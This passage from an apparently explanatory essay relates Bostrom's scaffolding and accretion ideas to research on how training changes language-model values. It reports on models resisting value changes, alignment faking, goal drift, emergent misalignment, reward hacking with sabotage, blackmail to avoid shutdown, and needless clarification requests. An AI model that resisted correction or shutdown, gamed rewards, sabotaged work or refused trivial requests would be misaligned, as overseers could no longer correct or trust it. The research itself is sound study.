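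Anthropic intends to relax this priority. It presents the priority as suited to a time when people can't yet verify an AI's values well, and expects to give AI systems more autonomy as trust in them grows.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude resembles Bostrom's scaffold goal of welcoming guidance. Under both, an AI should let its makers change its values while they are unsure those values are right. But scaffold goals are temporary, whereas Anthropic wants Claude to care about honesty and other people's welfare from the start, and to keep doing so. Anthropic expects to change how much weight oversight has compared with Claude's own judgement.

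The timing also differs. Anthropic makes greater autonomy depend on trust rather than on acting while the system is still weak, so Claude may be far more capable by the time it gets that autonomy. Bostrom's programmers would also write the guidance goal directly into the system, whereas Anthropic has to train Claude towards a written description and then find out how much of it Claude has adopted.

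## What later training does to the values a language model already has

Developers train language models in stages, and the later stages routinely change dispositions the model already has. Each later stage is therefore a partial test of whether one goal can be replaced by another, as motivational scaffolding requires. The test is only partial because researchers usually measure which opinions a model expresses or what it chooses in a simulation, and a model can have such tendencies without having a final goal.

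### The stages of training

In pretraining, a network learns from an enormous amount of text to predict each word, or part of a word, from those before it. The training program scores each prediction by its loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if p is 50% and about 0.11 if p is 90%. The program keeps adjusting the network's numbers to reduce the loss.

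Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the same network to predict the answers. The method is the same as in pretraining, but the dataset is far smaller.

The next stage, preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same request in which judges have marked the better one. In PPO, developers train a separate reward model to score answers as the judges would, then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Developers may also use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to one question and training reinforces those with above-average rewards.

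Suppose developers train a model to recommend trains over planes, and later train it to recommend planes. If it still recommends trains afterwards, it may have opposed the change, for example by recommending planes only while it believed it was in training. Only such opposition would be evidence of goal-content integrity. The old tendency could also persist simply because the second round of training was too weak, or covered holidays but not business trips. If the model now recommends planes in every context, it has lost the earlier disposition, or at least no longer acts on it.

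### Whether models oppose changes to their values

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how language models rate the prospect of having different values. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They then estimated a utility for each outcome from the answers.

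Mazeika and colleagues then added outcomes in which the model's own preference would reverse. If a model rates the fall in poverty at 3 and the kayak at 0.5, a future in which it preferred the kayak would be a reversal with a severity of 2.5. They asked the models to compare such futures with other outcomes, and calculated the correlation between the severity of a reversal and the utility the model gave it. A low correlation means the model especially dislikes the reversal of its strongest preferences. The correlation fell as models became larger, so larger models appeared less willing to accept a change in their values.

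Small models might appear more accepting partly because their answers are noisier. The same researchers found that small models have less consistent preferences, and inconsistent answers push any correlation towards zero. The questions also mix two reasons for disliking a reversal, since someone who would hate to start preferring kayaks to less poverty may think that less poverty is better rather than object to the change itself.

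Mazeika and colleagues caution that their results don't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values. They also changed the preferences of a small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without much trouble. Fine-tuning it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on choices held back for testing. But this is weak evidence about the largest models, which had the strongest preferences against reversals.

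In December 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues showed that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values even when no prompt tells them to. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) thought this raised the possibility that the most advanced models have goals beyond those in their instructions.

What a model has learned to say about itself also affects how it answers questions about such changes. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained several versions of five open-weight models, each on 1,200 short exchanges. In one version, the model learned to say that it is its objective and that replacing the objective would produce a different individual. The exchanges included no judgment that this would be bad and no guidance on what the model should do about it.

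Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who wanted to replace the model's objective, and asked the model whether it approved. On average, this version rejected the proposal 8 percentage points more often than the original models did. A version that had learned to say that it is its preferences rejected a change of preferences 24 points more often. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the trained models became less likely to reject changes to things they had not learned to identify with, so the training didn't make them more protective in general.

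The version that identified with its objective approved its own shutdown in 95% of responses when an identical system would take over its work, and in 52% when the replacement was unrelated. The original models approved in 47% and 58% of responses, respectively. This fits Bostrom's expectation that an agent may care more about its goal's survival than its own. But Hao and Ho had taught the model that any system with the same objective is the same individual, so it may only have been applying that definition.

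These were all answers to a single message about a hypothetical case, and a model that says it rejects a proposal might do nothing to stop it. Still, a team using motivational scaffolding would have good reason not to teach a system that it *is* its scaffold goal.

### Values that persist without opposition

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four small models through post-training to find out which stage sets the values a model expresses. They saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with its classifications 92% of the time.

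Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' answers quickly. When the researchers trained Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and of a neutral answer by only 0.01. People use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also picked up the datasets' tendencies. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

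Preference optimisation with two popular datasets usually had less effect. On abortion, for example, the probability of a supportive answer rose by between 0.05 and 0.11, depending on the method. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage rarely changes the values that supervised fine-tuning has set. "Rarely" may be too strong, because on climate change the increase was 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Both are larger than the increase that Alpaca produced on immigration.

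Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the datasets explained most of this persistence. The better and worse answers in a pair usually differed in length, tone or style, and seldom in opinion, so training models on them did little to change the opinions they expressed. To test this, the researchers wrote supportive and opposed answers to 9,453 prompts and labelled the same side as better throughout. When they favoured support, Llama-3-3B's answers on immigration shifted towards support by 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO, but didn't shift at all with PPO. When they favoured opposition, which the model had seldom expressed before, DPO moved its answers only part of the way towards opposition.

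PPO had so little effect probably because of a penalty that developers include to stop the model from changing too much. In simplified form, the training program tries to maximise

reward − β × distance from the earlier model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a new way of answering questions about immigration would earn 2 more points of reward but lies 5 units from the model's earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1 the change is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so training favours it. With β at 0.5 it is worth 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the old answers remain. Bhatia and colleagues confirmed that a smaller β allowed larger shifts. Someone who saw only the model's answers might think it was defending its opinion on immigration, when in fact the researchers had instructed the training program to preserve its earlier behaviour.

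Earlier dispositions can also persist in the reward model that scores the answers, since developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built from different language models differed in how much they favoured agency (roughly, getting ahead) over communion (getting along with others). More training on people's preferences reduced the inherited difference, but a large gap remained between some reward models even after more than 630,000 examples. If a scaffolding team used such a reward model to install a successor goal, the reward model's biases could become part of that goal.

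In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in much larger models. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models behaved much like the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. Both made the wrong choice in ethical dilemmas, answered harmful requests, refused harmless ones and cheated on a programming task at similar rates. The team warned against assuming the same of other companies' models. The comparison also can't show how hard these dispositions would have been to change, because the later training may not have been aimed at changing them.

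This kind of persistence is bad for scaffolding if it preserves the scaffold goal, but it would help accretion once a system had acquired good values. In both cases, if a disposition survived later training, developers would need to know whether their training method could have changed it before taking its survival as a sign of resistance.

### Why the newest training may be the easiest to undo

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how easily a model goes back to its earlier behaviour. By "resist" they mean a statistical tendency, not a motive. They compare a model to a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end. Pretraining, with its huge dataset, corresponds to the stiff spring, and fine-tuning to the soft one, which stretches more when someone pulls on the pair.

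The researchers support the comparison with a mathematical argument that treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If the pretraining dataset is k times as large as the fine-tuning dataset, then a small amount of new, unrelated training worsens the model's fit to the fine-tuning data roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. With a million pretraining documents for every hundred fine-tuning examples, k would be 10,000. The proof makes an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the researchers acknowledge that this assumption still needs testing.

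In one experiment, researchers divided a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each part. They then trained the first copy on answers written by the second, which moved it forward to a later stage of training, and trained the second on answers written by the first, which moved it back to an earlier one. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.2018 going forward and 0.1589 going back, equivalent to predicting each correct word with a probability of about 82% and 85%. Going back gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. But some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 versus 0.1721, and the earlier copy's answers may have been easier to predict for other reasons, such as simpler wording.

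A second experiment is closer to a change of goals. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. The models became less safe, and those trained on the largest number of safe examples, which had been the safest to begin with, deteriorated fastest and ended up the least safe. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models already being close to their pretrained behaviour. They found the same pattern when they taught models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

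This suggests that even after a successful replacement, further training for an unrelated purpose might weaken the successor goal sooner than older dispositions, because the successor would be learned late in training and probably from a small dataset. An agent with a stable final goal might behave differently, because it could try to influence its own training, whereas the model in Ji and colleagues' argument only fits whatever data it receives.

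### Replacing one set of opinions with another

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, came closer than the other studies to testing a replacement. They chose 200 American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. By fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of these answers, they made eleven versions of it. They scored each version by

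agreement = D / (D + R)

where D is the number of questions on which it gave the Democratic answer and R the number on which it gave the Republican one. The scores ranged from 0.00, for a version that never sided with Democrats, to 0.99. The researchers then tried to bring every version to 0.5 with further training.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought all eleven versions to 0.5 with mixtures of 40% to 60% Democratic answers, so their earlier training made little difference. DPO preserved much more of the earlier training's effect, and a balanced mixture left each version close to where it had started. A strongly Republican version needed a clear majority of Democratic answers to return to 0.5. When the later training included GRPO, some versions couldn't reach 0.5 with any mixture.

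GRPO can reinforce an answer only if the model produces it. Suppose the training program samples eight answers to each question, and the model gives the Democratic answer 1% of the time. All eight answers will be Republican about 92% of the time. They then get the same reward, so none is above average and the model doesn't change. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why GRPO has a weaker effect on confident models. It may also explain why GRPO failed to change the most one-sided versions. A model's opinions can therefore survive training even if the model has no motive to keep them.

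An agent with a stable final goal could produce the same effect deliberately by never trying the behaviour its trainers hoped to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning would avoid this, because the trainers supply the answers themselves. But an agent might still give the right answers during training to protect its goal, the possibility Carlsmith examined. A survey with fixed options can't distinguish such an agent from one whose values have changed.

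Even when the replacement seemed to work, the earlier training still affected how easily the model's answers could be changed. Liu and colleagues tried several interventions on versions that ended up favouring Republican answers. Under one, called Override, versions that had favoured Republican answers from the first stage changed 2% of their answers, while versions that had started out neutral changed 10%. Versions were also less stable if later training had reversed their first preference.

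When later training reverses a model's first preference, the new preference therefore seems easier to dislodge. A successor goal might likewise be less secure than a goal the system had from the start, even if both produced the same behaviour in ordinary tests.

### Goals changed by instruction

Developers can also give a model a goal in its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation. Changing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it tests whether the model follows a new goal, not whether training can replace an old one.

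Arike and colleagues studied goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. They had four models manage a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Simulated employees and investors then sent messages arguing for the other goal, without ordering the model to change. If a model put 80% of its available money into stocks that suited its assigned goal without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Models instructed to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93. They scored much lower when they were also told that this was their only goal and that they should ignore emissions.

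Another test resembles scaffolding in which the system knows its first goal is temporary. The model was told to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Models were generally worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones. A system given a new goal might make new decisions well but fail to undo what it did under the old one.

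The models seem to have drifted partly by copying their own earlier behaviour. When the researchers replaced a model's past responses with random nonsense, it became less able to pursue its goal as the amount of nonsense increased. They consider this only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. But several of those models began to drift when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. This also suggests that they were copying its behavior.

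Menon and colleagues then had models pursue profit for 15 rounds before editing their system prompts to make reducing emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers couldn't tell whether these two had missed the edit or had chosen to follow the earlier pattern. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason at length before acting. If it had been defending profit as a final goal, more reasoning should have helped it continue, so inattention or habit is the more likely explanation.

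## How far values learned in training spread beyond what was taught

Training a language model on one subject can change how it behaves on many others. Bostrom feared something like this for associative value accretion, as when an AI that learns to share toys cuts one in half. He also asked what makes values form around persons rather than flowerpots. Researchers can now study both problems by training a model on one narrow subject and testing it on others.

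### A lesson in insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, paired with answers whose code had security flaws (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Afterwards, the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

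People rarely generalise this way. A programmer who spent a year writing careless code might become careless in other work, but would be unlikely to start advocating human extinction.

Betley and colleagues found the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found more misalignment on all six of its tests. Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points for deception and 13.4 points on a general alignment test. But the paper cites earlier work in which insecure code produced no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models that were better aligned to begin with tended to deteriorate more, though they may have been more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

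The effect also occurs outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found it in models trained on incorrect advice in several subjects, which caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

Most of these percentages come from short tests, sometimes with fewer than ten questions, in which another language model judges the answers. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and excluded any on the subject of the training. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no misalignment, so the misalignment came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

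They also found that two models that behaved badly at nearly the same overall rate could do so in quite different ways. Earlier work they cite had found that training on insecure code tends to produce control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on incorrect advice tends to produce directly harmful recommendations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity on questions before fine-tuning to partly predict which ones it would answer badly afterwards. The spread therefore isn't random, but a developer would probably not have foreseen it from the training data alone.

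### The same behaviour for a different reason

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment then largely disappeared. These models had learned to write the same code, so the broad misalignment must have depended on what the code suggested about its writer.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported emergent misalignment from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating instead of doing its task. The cheating arose in production reinforcement learning, whereas Betley's team had built a dataset of bad answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that such misalignment can occur in realistic post-training. A third-party summary by persona-garden-patch, *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, lists a desire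 for world domination and impulses to sabotage among the things that appeared when Claude learned to cheat on coding tasks, though nobody had rewarded either.

The study is also a source for inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training prompt to request the unwanted behaviour or present it as acceptable. Training still reinforces the behaviour, but the model is now following an instruction. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. They report that models trained on insecure code do not become broadly misaligned if the prompts explicitly request insecure code.

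Two 2025 papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* examine why this works. *Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* suggests that the instruction leaves training with less to change. *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* sketches a mathematical model of the same idea. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks normally and on 90% when told to cheat, and training pushes cheating to 100%. Training adds 90 percentage points without the instruction but only 10 with it, so even if the whole 10-point increase carries over to ordinary prompts, the model would cheat on 20% of them. As this predicts, prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training left less of it afterwards.

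Designers using accretion would therefore have to control how an AI interprets its lessons. An AI that deceived people in a training exercise might learn either to play a role or to deceive, depending on how it interpreted the exercise.

### Reading about AI before learning to be one

The pretraining data of language models contains a lot of text about AI, including fiction in which machines turn on their makers. Tice and colleagues tested whether such text affects a model's later behavior. They pretrained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, changing only the text about AI. Two versions were also trained on millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of their training text, in which AIs faced high-stakes situations and behaved well (for one version) or badly (for the other).

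The researchers then told each version that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make it adopt the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values. This question is about goal-content integrity, and the models answering it had learned only to predict text. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

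| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations covered by the extra documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The second column of figures matters more because the extra documents nearly supplied the answers for the first. Good examples still made a large difference in the second column, but bad examples made none.

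All versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary version still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The influence of the bad examples did not last in the same way, and the version trained on them ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. This may be because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly.

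Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and their two-choice questions were simple. Training on text about good AIs also failed to protect the models against emergent misalignment.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, gives more reason for caution. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model, on part of the same synthetic text after pretraining, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, without any safety training. On questions like those Tice and colleagues used, the good and bad documents still had the expected effects, though the differences were smaller. On more realistic tests, such as whether an agent would cheat on an impossible coding task, the choice of documents made no consistent difference. In conversation tests, models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as those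 trained without the extra documents. The benefit there may have come from training on any text about alignment, rather than specifically on text about AIs that behaved well.

### Teaching values in writing before behaviour

A more direct method is to teach a model a written account of its values, then train it to act on them. Among current methods, this is the closest to motivational scaffolding's order of concepts before goals, though the model has no scaffold goal to remove.

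The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment with two identical models. One first trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux, to pro-American values. The other trained on documents that attributed them to affordability. Both models then learned the same cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. The cheese lessons fitted both values equally well, so the earlier documents determined which concept the value formed around. The researchers used text to do what Bostrom thought an innate mechanism did in people.

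Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on Anthropic's models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then gave it ordinary chat training. In one test, a fictional scenario where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model chose blackmail 19% of the time, compared with 65% without the documents. None of the stories was written to address blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit of the documents survived reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

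Examples of good behaviour did much less by themselves. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations very similar to those in the tests, its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for declining. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) in which the AI only advises a user who faces the dilemma worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the examples that were closer to the tests.

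Training directly on the test situations can also hide the problem Bostrom described. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not. Sonnet 4.5 had learned how to behave in the test situations without learning the reasons for behaving that way. Teaching a model those reasons makes this less likely, at least in the situations Anthropic has tested.

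A model can know its intended values without acting on them. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that when researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about traits they wanted it to have, early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team needed further training on example conversations, and spent many weeks getting the documents to help at all. Kutasov and colleagues noticed a similar gap when they asked a model what Claude believes and then what it believes itself. The answers differed, even in Claude Opus 4.5. In motivational scaffolding, this would correspond to the stage when the AI has a good concept of happiness but the programmers haven't yet made happiness its goal.

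How early the teaching should start is less clear. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, to about 10% of the pretraining documents. They compared a model trained on these reflections throughout pretraining with one trained on them only at the end, and gave both the same post-training. Only the first model made better choices than ordinary models in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, whereas the other still ranked learning and creativity highest. Starting early improved results on the dilemmas by about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and by 19 points in a model with 3 billion parameters that was also trained on five times as much text.

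Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with misalignment rates after post-training of 15.2% and 13.2%, respectively. The two results may differ because Tice and colleagues' documents described situations much like their test questions, while Minder and colleagues' dilemmas required the model to extend general principles. Late teaching may be enough for handling familiar situations but not for extending principles. If so, waiting for a finished set of concepts has a drawback that Bostrom didn't consider, and the better plan would resemble accretion, with values and concepts growing together.

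### Associations or characters

These results fit two accounts of how training gives a model values. In the first, values form by association with whatever concepts were active during training, as in shard theory. In the second, pretraining teaches the model to simulate a huge variety of characters, and later training selects among them. Marks and colleagues call this the persona selection model, and they predict what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would respond to the request that way.

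A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this would explain emergent misalignment. Suppose that by the model's estimate there is a 98% chance that the assistant it is simulating is conscientious, and a 2% chance that it is malicious. A conscientious assistant slips an unrequested flaw into its code once in 1,000 tasks, and a malicious one does so every second time. After a single flawed answer, the probability that the assistant is malicious is

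(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 91%.

If the user had asked for flawed code, and both characters would have supplied it equally often, the probability would stay at 2%. Real training changes a network gradually and may not follow this rule, but the example shows why the security course made such a difference. It also suggests that the models generalise in a human way, though not in the way accretion requires. People who catch a stranger planting flaws in software will suspect him of worse. The model seems to make a similar judgement from its training, and then behaves like the person it has inferred.

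*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) is the most direct test of the two accounts. It found that four unrelated kinds of bad training drew on the same small set of patterns in a model's internal activity, and that these patterns existed before the fine-tuning. Suppressing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had never had the bad training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. The researchers also tested whether misalignment spreads because training happens to alter parts of the network that serve unrelated behaviour. If so, removing the same patterns from the training updates should have reduced misalignment, but the rate was still 26.6%.

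Other work supports the view that models learn the characters before post-training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls the effect, and Marks and colleagues note that the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such representations appear early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research in a test scenario if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Minder and colleagues' method was much less effective when post-training didn't connect the assistant to the character from pretraining.

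Association explains other results better. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on mixtures of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. The models looked well aligned on standard tests but gave misaligned answers when a system prompt mentioned coding, and the more insecure code they had seen, the more often this happened. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that behaviour suppressed by inoculation tends to return when a prompt puts the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. That evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviours in one family of models. Still, both findings resemble the behaviour of the maze network, whose choice between cheese and corner depended on the layout. Minder and colleagues define a persona as having consistent values across situations, so a model that is kind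 in conversation but malicious when it sees a coding prompt doesn't have one persona in their sense.

Models also pick up habits that reveal little about character. Google DeepMind's team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, and wrote training examples to teach this. Each example was reasonable, but there were so many that the model began asking for clarification when someone asked what 1 + 1 was. It is simpler to suppose that the model learned this response from its frequency in training than that it took on an absurdly cautious character.

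Training can also damage a model's ability to play different characters, as well as select among them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmful data became worse at playing different people, giving more extreme and less consistent answers in each role. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the relevant features to web text about villains and domination. But training on text with these themes wasn't enough to cause emergent misalignment, and the form of the answers seemed to matter too.

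The two accounts are compatible if association determines which situations call up a character, and the character brings its other traits with it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) supports this combination. The researchers taught a model to cheat only under a particular instruction, such as one to act as a competitor, and the cheating stayed largely within that role. When they trained the model beforehand to behave in the role as it did by default, the cheating spread almost completely, and their measure of how narrow the cheating was fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

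The character account predicts that if training selected a whole character, its traits should appear together, so a model that had become deceptive should also show the other vices of a deceiver. Researchers haven't settled whether this is true. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't specify how coherent the new character will be, or how much of the model's behaviour it will explain. Domingues and colleagues found that models with equal overall rates have different faults, which suggests either several distinct characters or a patchwork of traits. If it is a patchwork, a developer who tested a model for deception and found none would learn little about whether it had picked up other faults.
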